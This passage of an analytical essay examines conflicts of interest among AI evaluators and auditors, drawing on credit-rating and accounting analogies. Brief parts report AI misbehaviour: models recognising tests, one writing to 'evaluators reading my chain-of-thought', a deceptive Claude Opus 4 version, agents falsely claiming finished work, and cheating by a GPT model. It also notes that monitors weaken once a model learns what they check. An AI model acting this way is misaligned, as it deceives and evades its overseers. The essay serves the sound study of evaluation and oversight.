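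But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after adjusting for hidden differences between industries. Competition seems to help in some other trades. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that it improved stock analysts' work. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts. They also learn quickly whether they were right, while rating agencies may wait years to find out, since some companies' bonds last for 20 years.

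AI developers have more power over their auditors than bond issuers had over Moody's and S&P. Both agencies rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay. An AI developer can refuse to commission an audit, and an auditor may have little to publish without the developer's cooperation.

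### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

Auditors often reply that they would be foolish to risk their reputation for one client. Thomas McGuire, a former executive at Moody's, said in 1995 that the agency's main concern was to preserve its track record, adding, "That's our bread and butter." Becker and Milbourn cite supporting evidence from a study of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

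In *Rating the Raters* (2009), the economists Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet modelled when this defence should hold for an agency that rates complex financial products and also has other income. In their model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from the other business, which it would lose if investors stopped trusting it. If most of its income comes from complex products, it is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. A good record can therefore make an auditor more dangerous, because readers are less likely to question its findings.

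Selling tools can therefore keep an auditor honest if the buyers are other businesses, but it has the opposite effect if the buyer is the developer being audited. Suppose the auditor in the first example also earns $4 million a year in profit from selling monitors to other businesses, and would lose those customers if it were caught softening a report. Over five years it would have $20 million at stake, twice the amount above which honest reporting is more profitable.

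In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model of credit rating agencies (*The Credit Ratings Game*, 2012), agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value. Competition makes matters worse because issuers can shop around for the best rating. Few readers of an AI audit could spot a test that was too easy, so many would have to take the result on trust.

Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, is the best-known example of reputation failing to keep an auditor strict. It audited Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and overstated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Early in 2001, senior partners at Andersen discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that fees from the company might reach $100 million a year, and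 decided to keep it as a client.

After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients began to leave. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had almost no business left.

The inequality predicts that Andersen would have reported candidly on Enron. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. With the same margin, period and chances as in the first example, a candid report would have cost Andersen about $26 million on average, while a lenient one would have cost it about $465 million through the risk of exposure.

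One likely reason this wasn't enough is that the Houston partners who handled Enron's account depended on it far more than Andersen as a whole did, while partners around the world shared the loss when the firm collapsed. An AI auditor could have the same problem if the person leading an audit hopes the developer will hire them. But fees can't be the whole explanation, because Enron also deceived its auditors.

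### How AI auditing differs

Much of an auditor's reputation consists of the profit it expects from other clients. Suppose an auditor has n equally profitable clients and would lose them all if outsiders caught it softening a report. The profit per client then cancels out of the inequality, and candour pays only if:

n > chance of losing the client ÷ chance of exposure

With the earlier chances of 50% and 5%, candour is more profitable only if the auditor has more than ten clients. Ten clients paying equal fees would each provide 10% of the total, which is roughly the share at which financial rule-makers start to worry about a single client. If the auditor's only clients were four frontier developers, candour would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 12.5%.

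Lenient audits may also be less likely to be exposed in AI. When a company defaults on its bonds, everyone can see it and look up the old rating. In Gujarat, engineers could measure the same chimney about ten days after the auditor. An AI audit may rely on confidential documents and on a version of the model that the public never uses, so few outsiders can repeat it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes don't disclose who tested their models.

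If a model that passed an audit later causes harm, the auditor can say that the developer changed it after the audit. This may well be true, because developers often update their models and the software around them. Readers of the audit would struggle to tell whether it was lenient or was honest but is now out of date.

A lenient auditor may still be caught. Several organisations may test the same model, just as Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds, and an evaluator that reports far fewer problems than the others will have to explain why. Government institutes and outside researchers can also test released models. These checks work better for claims about a model's behaviour than for claims about what happens inside the company.

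Developers can also punish candid evaluators, including non-profits, by denying them access to their next model. If access is worth as much to a non-profit as $1 million of profit is to a company, the inequality gives the same result for both. An evaluator that refuses fees therefore reduces its conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

Even without any threat from developers, auditors may do poor work because good work costs more. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which AI companies must hire an auditor and can see how good it is. In the model, good auditors can detect unsafe behaviour but make a loss, while bad ones detect nothing and break even. Without government support, auditors therefore choose to be bad. This result follows from the profits the model assumes, so it isn't evidence that good AI audits lose money in practice.

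In the model, a flat government subsidy for every audit changes nothing, because bad auditors receive it too. Rewarding auditors for each unsafe company they catch can also fail, because companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, who then earns no reward. Government incentives worked less well with about 10 AI companies than with 50, which is discouraging for frontier AI, where there are few developers.

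Some differences make AI auditors more likely to be honest. Developers have reason to want the truth, since a flaw is cheaper to fix if an auditor finds it before release than if customers find it later. Many evaluators also chose the work because they worry about AI, and could earn more elsewhere. But a developer can want the full truth for itself and still want a lenient public report. An auditor can provide both by describing a flaw fully to the developer and only vaguely in the published report.

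### What a clean report is worth

Leniency changes what readers can learn from a report. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI systems are unsafe. A strict auditor passes one unsafe system in five, and a lenient one passes three in five. Both pass 95% of safe systems.

| Of 100 systems | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that pass | 4 | 12 |
| Safe systems that pass | 76 | 76 |
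| Clean reports | 80 | 88 |
| Chance that a system with a clean report is unsafe | 5% | 14% |

Without an audit, the chance that a system is unsafe is 20%. A clean report from the strict auditor lowers that chance to 5%, while one from the lenient auditor lowers it to almost 14%. If an unsafe system would cost a hospital $10 million, the hospital's expected loss is $2 million without an audit, $0.5 million after a clean report from the strict auditor and almost $1.4 million after one from the lenient auditor. A hospital that mistook the lenient auditor for the strict one would therefore underestimate its expected loss after a clean report by almost $0.9 million.

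An unbiased auditor can also pass unsafe systems. According to Brundage and colleagues, a limited audit would miss dangerous abilities that take sophisticated testing to reveal, as well as gaps between a developer's documents and what its staff do. A lenient auditor could therefore avoid finding problems by agreeing to a limited audit.

In Gujarat, 59% of the plants that chose their own auditors exceeded the limit for particulates, but the auditors reported only 7% as doing so. Even if all of those reports were correct, 52% of the plants broke the limit and were among the 93% that received clean reports. So at least 56% of the plants with clean reports were breaking the limit. A regulator who already knew that 59% of all the plants broke it would have learned almost nothing from a clean report.

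Readers often won't know whether an auditor is strict or lenient. If half the auditors are strict and half are lenient, a system with a clean report has about a 10% chance of being unsafe. Readers will then trust the strict auditor too little and the lenient one too much. A clean report earns a developer the same credit from either auditor, and the lenient one is more likely to give it, so the strict auditor may lose business.

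A critical report from a lenient auditor can still be very informative. Suppose the auditor also gives safe systems the benefit of the doubt and passes 99% of them. It would then fail about nine of every 100 systems, and eight of those nine would be unsafe. So readers should take it seriously when an auditor criticises a developer that pays it.

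## What has happened when AI evaluators took money, access or owners from AI developers?

In the best-known AI cases, critics have found undisclosed funding, unequal treatment and shared owners, but no proof that an evaluator changed a finding to please a developer. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers often see drafts first, and a finding softened at that stage would be hard to detect. Outsiders can more easily see which ties evaluators accept, when they disclose them and how they respond to objections.

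### Charging fees and refusing them

Apollo Research asks developers to pay for evaluations, while METR doesn't accept money from them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists four rules. Apollo accepts no work where its pay depends on the result. It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, only payment under the evaluation contracts. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of evaluations of that developer. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

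Within those limits, Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry and thinks evaluators in such an industry should earn a proper fee. There is a good argument for this, since Gujarat's plants paid their auditors less than proper measurements usually cost, and some auditors probably skipped the measurements.

But Apollo has an incentive to keep earning even a proper fee, and its published rules don't limit how much of its income may come from one developer. The rules date from November 2025, two months before Apollo announced that it was becoming a company and building products. They don't cover a developer that buys both an evaluation and a monitor, but Apollo published only part of its internal policy, so it may have a rule for this.

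METR's rules on donations have become stricter. It was once open to donations from employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept any donation made by a frontier company's employees or at their direction.

| | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Generally asks for a market price | Takes none |
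| Grants or investment from developers | Refuses them from any organisation it evaluates | Takes none |
| Donations from developers' staff | Not covered in the published rules | Refuses them from frontier companies' staff |
| Remaining conflicts of interest | Staff with a stake sit out that evaluation | Discloses them in the report concerned |

METR can afford to refuse payment from AI developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. An evaluator would have to carry out about 71 audits to bring in as much at $1 million each, the figure Brundage and colleagues suggested for a moderate audit. Few evaluators could raise that sum from donors, so METR's policy is hard for the whole industry to copy.

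The free tokens METR gets from developers are still a kind of payment, because METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, which lowers its general running costs. If a developer withdrew them, METR could use donations to buy tokens for public models, but donations could not replace its access to unreleased models and internal documents.

### What METR published about Anthropic

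METR has repeatedly used its access to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of models automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response. METR published an updated review alongside the original and explained the differences.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence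 suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. After its comments, the reviewers changed some wording and improved some of their methods, but changed no conclusions. The unused veto may still have influenced the reviewers, because they knew about it while they wrote, but they published severe criticism anyway.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Akinai's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic cannot veto the team's risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

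METR had a team inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

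The work led to two publications on 5 November, including METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about wording. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal but not yet doubling its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been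 more informative than "less than two". METR needed private access to make this correction.

### What METR could not publish

The other publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

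Readers can examine the benchmark results, but these leave a lot of room for doubt. Using Anthropic's own index of model ability, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these numbers alone, the pace of progress could have hardly changed or almost tripled. METR's conclusion therefore depends partly on redacted evidence that readers must take on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

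Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a competitor could use details of how Anthropic trains its models. But a developer could give the same reason for hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR saw what Anthropic removed and could warn readers if it mattered. This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't let other scientists check METR's judgment.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. One reason she gave in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) was that this makes it harder for developers to get away with using "overly-friendly evaluators". A lenient evaluator can defend a vague verdict more easily than each step from published evidence to a conclusion. Cotra accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. She thought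 METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had come close to her standard, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November assessment fell further short of that standard.

Access also restricts what evaluators can say outside their reports. Under METR's confidentiality rules, as of February 2026, staff should not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. Except in official communication, they should also avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer has anything close to a certain ability. Developers would be unlikely to share their secrets without such rules, but the rules also prevent some of the people who know most about developers' safety practices from speaking freely about them.

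These terms are better than some that METR accepted before. During one earlier evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They could not veto the industry-wide report, though METR said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability either.

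METR's criticism of Anthropic is consistent with the idea that refusing fees makes reviewers stricter, but doesn't prove it. Apollo asks for fees, but it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 was unusually deceptive. To separate the effect of payment from the effect of access, a developer could give a paid team and an unpaid team the same documents and let both publish before either saw the other's report.

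### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

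On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025, a contractor using the name Meemi complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement until the paper was revised. Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

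Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. According to the Stanford mathematician Carina Hong, six major contributors had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

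Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the o3 score was genuine, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, less than half of OpenAI's figure. Epoch suggested innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released model was not the same as the one from December. Epoch's publication of the lower score is evidence against leniency toward its sponsor.

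Epoch also withheld about 50 problems from OpenAI to check for cheating. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the problems but has learned enough answers to score 25% on those its developer has seen. It would solve about five of the 50 hidden problems, rather than the 12 or 13 that a 25% score would predict. Chance typically changes a result like this by about two problems, so the check would probably expose this difference. It could easily miss a rise from 10% to 14%, which is only two problems in 50.

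OpenAI could also benefit without training on the answers, by studying the problems to see what kinds of mathematics its models were bad at. Competitors couldn't do this. Readers comparing developers' results did not know that OpenAI owned most of the test until Epoch confirmed it in January, about ten weeks after the benchmark's release.

### Chatbot Arena and the developers it ranks

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley helped start in 2023, rates AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Developers advertise high ratings, which can attract customers and investors.

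*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study published by Singh, Nan and colleagues in April 2025, found that the site let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with freely available weights had received about 30% combined. Developers can use this data to train models that suit the voters' tastes.

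Testing many versions can raise a score even if none is better than the others. Suppose Meta's 27 versions were equally good, and that luck typically moved each version's rating up or down by 10 points. The luckiest version would score about 20 points too high on average. A developer that tested only one version would get no boost on average. The site could remove this advantage by counting only the votes cast after the developer had chosen a version.

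Some versions really are better in practice, and this was one of the operators' main replies. They compared the study's reasoning to calling a basketball league unfair because its best shooter scores more often than the average player. They said that their policy on private tests had been public since 2024, that any developer could submit models, and that a developer that chose to test less had not been treated unfairly. They disputed several of the study's figures but agreed to improve how the site chose which models to show.

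Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models the site ranked, so they had a conflict of interest too. But an incident earlier that month supported their concern about selective results. Meta had reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, while the public version ranked around thirtieth. The site's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the policy.

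Chatbot Arena's operators formed a company, LMArena, which raised $100 million in May 2025. In September it began selling evaluations to businesses and model developers. By December its sales were running at about $30 million a year, and in January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. Developers can therefore pay LMArena for evaluations while the public uses its rankings to compare those developers.

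Because the public casts the votes, the company can't sell a higher place directly. Bias is more likely to come from the rules, such as how many private tests a developer gets or how often the site shows that developer's models. Singh and colleagues found unequal treatment before the company sold evaluations, so those sales can't have caused it. One possible reason is that a leaderboard needs the most famous models to attract visitors. Selling evaluations gives the company another reason to keep large developers happy, but there is no public evidence that buying one has improved any developer's ranking.

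### When a developer owns the safety company

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software for finding weaknesses in AI systems. More than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

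A business could use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with other developers' models, and after the purchase OpenAI would own that tool. OpenAI could favour itself without falsifying any result, for example by putting more effort into tests that its own models pass or by updating the tool more slowly for other developers' models. It would also decide which weaknesses in Frontier to describe to customers.

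OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source software. Anyone can inspect the code, so outsiders could spot an unfair test and make their own version without it. They would have more trouble noticing a test that OpenAI had decided not to write. Promptfoo's chief executive, Ian Webster, said joining OpenAI would let the team work faster, which is a real benefit. A weakness found by a tool inside the platform may reach the engineers who can fix it much sooner. Customers choosing between developers still have a reason to run a second tool that none of those developers owns.

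A smaller stake creates a weaker conflict of interest. Anthropic was one of the investors when Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in April 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the investment reflected his belief that interpretability was among the best bets for making AI models understandable. Goodfire announced the investment itself.

Goodfire now also assesses models inside OpenAI. If Anthropic has kept its shares, it partly owns a company that examines its main competitor. This could bias Goodfire against OpenAI, while the fees and access it gets from OpenAI could bias it in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI also has to trust that nothing confidential that Goodfire learns will reach an investor. But small shareholders usually have little control over a company, and there is no public evidence that Goodfire has favoured either developer.

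OpenAI was reportedly interested in buying Goodfire, which Anthropic partly owned, for more than $5 billion. The deal would have been odd because OpenAI would have paid Anthropic, its competitor, more than $50 million for every 1% of Goodfire that Anthropic owned.

Apollo's published rules would have barred it from accepting an investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire, because Apollo evaluates Anthropic's models. But those rules cover only money that comes from the developer itself. Menlo Ventures, which led Goodfire's funding round, is also a major investor in Anthropic. A shared investor can gain from a developer's success much as the developer does, and an evaluator that checked only for direct investment by developers would miss this.

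OpenAI's connection with Adaptive Security raises a different problem. Adaptive trains employees to resist deception by sending them simulated attacks, such as a phone call in a clone of their boss's voice. In April 2025 it raised $43 million in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI manages the fund, but its money has come from Microsoft and other partners.

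Adaptive Security doesn't evaluate OpenAI's models, so the conflict of interest is an incentive to exaggerate a threat rather than to soften a report. Developers of powerful AI make convincing impersonation easier, and a fund run by one of them, OpenAI, gains when businesses pay for protection against it. Sam Altman made a similar complaint about Anthropic in 2026, when he said it was building a bomb and selling the shelter. The comparison is loose, because many companies' tools can clone a voice, and OpenAI earns far more from its models than it could from a stake in one training company. The threat is also real, since criminals already use cloned voices for fraud.

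### SaferAI and an Anthropic investor's money

Donations can also connect an evaluator to a developer. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well AI developers manage risk, and Anthropic has consistently come first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, argues that the ratings have a structural conflict of interest. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round, $124 million in 2021, and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on projects including the rating method. The article adds that SaferAI has published no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

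The newsletter is not a strong source, because it gives $336 million first as one philanthropic funder's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as the same funder's spending on all causes since 2011. Its account of SaferAI also includes evidence against bias. It says SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, but the scores it gives show only two reductions, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. It says that SaferAI's criticisms are specific and that its method, which covers 65 criteria, is published.

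The downgrades show that SaferAI will criticise a company its funder has invested in, but they don't show that its ranking is fair. A biased rater could lower Anthropic's score while lowering its competitors' scores by more, so the gap between developers is better evidence than Anthropic's score alone. In July 2025, TIME reported that SaferAI had given Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%. The small gap suggests that SaferAI wasn't trying to make Anthropic look much safer than its closest competitor, but even a slight bias on a few criteria could have decided which company came first.

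A rating from the same month by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, seems to support SaferAI's. The institute asked a panel of experts to grade developers, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Tallinn also co-founded the institute, so the two ratings are less independent than they look, but the experts set the grades themselves, which makes a shared bias less likely.

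Some of Tallinn's money may also have reached METR. Its supporters include donors who followed recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. METR still published its criticism of Anthropic, so a link to an Anthropic investor doesn't guarantee a friendly review. But METR's ban on employees' donations doesn't cover this link.

An evaluator that avoids developers' money can end up dependent on a few donors. The newsletter reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when its expenses were $2.9 million. The tax filing gives no reason for the fall, which could reflect when large grants arrived. But a non-profit with income this uneven has reason to worry about what its donors think, and some of those donors own shares in AI developers.

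SaferAI could answer much of the criticism without giving up Tallinn's money. It could publish his financial interest beside each rating, exclude Anthropic's staff from work on the rating method, and ask outsiders with no stake in any developer to score the same documents. If the outsiders also ranked Anthropic first, readers would have much less reason to suspect the funder's influence.

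## Does selling to AI developers keep a safety company on its mission or pull it off?

A safety organisation that refuses developers' money often depends on a few donors, which is one reason to look for customers. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, gives several more in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay he published when Apollo became a company in January 2026. He argues that people who worry about the risks of advanced AI should found companies that sell tools to reduce those risks. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that could competently run a safety research project that would take a human expert at least six months.

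### The case for selling safety

Hobbhahn's main claim is that in a few fields, improving a product for customers also reduces extreme risks. A bank wants to stop its AI agents leaking private data, and a frontier developer wants to stop its models scheming. These are different problems, but a company that learns to build reliable monitors for the bank can adapt them for the developer. It can also learn faster from the everyday failures of thousands of agents than from rare cases of scheming. Some remedies, such as limits on which files an agent can open, work for both problems without changes, since they protect against human thieves and against a model with its own aims.

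Hobbhahn also thinks the market could be large, because IT security is about 5–10% the size of the IT market. If AI safety had the same share of a trillion-dollar AI market, it would bring in $50–100 billion a year. He acknowledges that the share could be much lower if making AI safe turns out to be easy, or much higher if safety is the only thing limiting AI's use. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the money would go towards preventing catastrophes, since customers pay mainly to avoid their own losses.

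Automated safety research needs capital. AI systems may soon be able to design, run and improve evaluations with little human help, and Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. METR's $71 million in commitments shows that donors can sometimes provide that much. Hobbhahn's guess that investors move faster than donors may be the better argument for taking investment. Luthien, a safety non-profit that also decided to become a PBC in 2026, complained that grants did not keep pace with the market for coding agents.

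If safety is profitable, companies that care only about profit should eventually provide it. Hobbhahn thinks they would start too late, because a catastrophe has to be prevented before any customer has suffered one. They would also have trouble hiring, since most people who understand the extreme risks work at frontier developers or safety non-profits.

He doesn't think all safety work should be for sale. Theory and most policy research have no obvious customers, so a company that depended on sales would feel pressure to drop them. Apollo Research said it would keep using donations to help pay for its governance work and some of its research.

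### Does today's safety work carry over?

The argument depends on work on today's AI carrying over to far more capable systems, an assumption Hobbhahn himself calls "very load-bearing." He expects those systems to be larger versions of current ones, with the same basic design and much more training on long tasks. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would lose much of its value if that reasoning became unreadable. But the model would probably still write code and send commands to other software, and a monitor could check those.

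If he is wrong, a company that sells monitors for today's agents may be spending its best researchers' time on a distraction. The company could check by keeping an old copy of a monitor and testing it on each new generation of models, with planted faults of similar seriousness and the same rate of false alarms. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the faults today and each new generation cuts that share by a fifth. After four generations it would catch only 37%. The company could hide the decline from customers by updating its product, but tests of the old copy would show that little of the original work had carried over to newer models.

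Some of the evidence about evaluations is already discouraging. In July 2025, Apollo Research reported that its tests for the precursors of scheming had limited power to predict how models did in its tests for scheming itself. More capable models also recognise tests more often. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it mentioned much more often that it might be under test, and once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Hobbhahn warned the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading, according to Apollo Research's blog.

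This evidence counts most against tests that a model can recognise. A monitor watches an agent doing real work, so it doesn't depend on a convincing staged situation. It may still fail if the model learns what the monitor checks for. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising safety product, but he wrote in January that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

### How customers can pull a company sideways

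Hobbhahn also describes how a safety company could go wrong by "getting pulled sideways". A company starts by selling safety evaluations to AI developers. The developers then ask for tests of general ability and for training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. This work pays better, so the company does more of it.

A company that sells evaluations can easily start selling training environments because the two have nearly the same parts. Both give a model a task and score the result. In training, the developer also uses the score to adjust the model, and repeats this many times. A company that can test whether a model fixes software without cheating could use the same staff and programs to train models to fix software.

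Monitors can change in a similar way, because a program that watches agents for dangerous actions can also measure how well they work, and more customers may want that. Finally, a company that finds too few frontier developers to sell to may turn to ordinary businesses, whose needs have less to do with extreme risks.

The public cases from 2025 and 2026, such as Apollo Research's Watcher, are milder than these examples. Apollo's *Watcher* describes monitors that block irreversible actions, such as deleting files, and others that look for agents drifting off task, making the wrong fix or claiming to have finished without checking. The faults in the second group can waste a customer's money without endangering anyone. Apollo promoted Watcher as a way to avoid choosing between productivity and safety. Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that Watcher's users include multinational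 companies and that it checks trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, every month.

Watcher therefore has some of the traits Hobbhahn warned about, but they don't show that Apollo has left its mission. An agent that falsely says it has finished a job is deceiving its user, and Apollo found the same fault when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for scheming in 2025. In December 2026, the company was still publishing research on how training produces bad behaviour. It would be more worrying if Watcher's new features mostly improved the agents' work while its ability to catch deception stopped improving.

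Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is closer to a service for the developer. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as describing the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" and the main audience as its own researchers. He thought this looked a lot like contract work. Debugging a training run can make a model safer, more capable or both. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, which would help people outside OpenAI.

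A safety organisation can face this pull before it has any customers. Luthien became a company partly because Seldon Lab, a start-up programme it had joined, requires participants to be for-profit. Hobbhahn had proposed giving researchers about six months of funding to find out whether their work could become a product, and having them choose a legal form only afterwards. He listed Seldon Lab among the programmes that came close to his proposal.

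A reader of Hobbhahn's essay who was also thinking of building safety monitors suggested asking whether an AI developer that cared about safety only when it made money would build the same product. If so, the product may mainly make AI more useful. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors probably would make some commercial uses of AI more effective. But he thought they were unlikely to speed up frontier AI, because developers already had hundreds of employees working on that. He judged the benefits to be greater than the risk. The reader pointed out that monitors could also make AI models more profitable, which might attract more investment in AI.

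### A good reason every time

Hobbhahn says he worries about motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do. Almost every decision to trade safety for profit has some argument in its favour. For example, selling training environments might help a company grow and so increase its safety budget. Monitoring ordinary mistakes might teach its engineers how to catch dangerous ones.

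Another reader of the essay argued that because successful start-ups often change direction, founders should first sell whatever customers want and return to safety later with more money and a larger team. This could work, but a company could use the same argument every year to put off safety work and never return to it.

Outsiders can check some of these arguments. Suppose a company has 40 safety researchers and moves 10 of them to building training environments. If the profit pays for 15 new safety researchers, the safety team grows to 45. If it pays for only 5, the team shrinks to 35. If the company predicts that the team will grow and publishes its staff numbers, outsiders can see whether it was right. Those numbers wouldn't measure any harm from making AI more capable sooner.

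### Credibility without power

Critics of evaluation groups argue that even an honest and focused evaluator can do harm. A developer invites outside experts, sets the terms of their access and decides whether to release the model. The public hears that independent experts examined it and assumes someone could have stopped the release. Evaluators can't prove a model safe, but their involvement can lead people to accept its release unless someone proves it dangerous. The work also occupies talented people who might otherwise campaign for laws with real force.

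Developers and evaluators both describe outside assessments in ways that support part of this argument. OpenAI says that these assessments help validate its safety claims and that it aims to "foster trust" by inviting them. Apollo Research says that an independent reviewer can study confidential material and report only a conclusion, "lending credibility to the developers' claims". Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

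Lending credibility can be legitimate, as when accountants approve honest accounts. It becomes harmful when readers think the check was more thorough or more powerful than it was, and evaluators have tried to prevent that. Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions* emphasises that evaluations alone can't assure the safety of an AI system. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that placing evaluators inside developers "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

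Apollo's record suggests that evaluators have little power over releases. None of its eighteen assessment summaries mentions a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of the findings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of it.

Developers can also control publication. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. OpenAI could have blocked the report, but it allowed METR to say that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

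### What outside testers have changed

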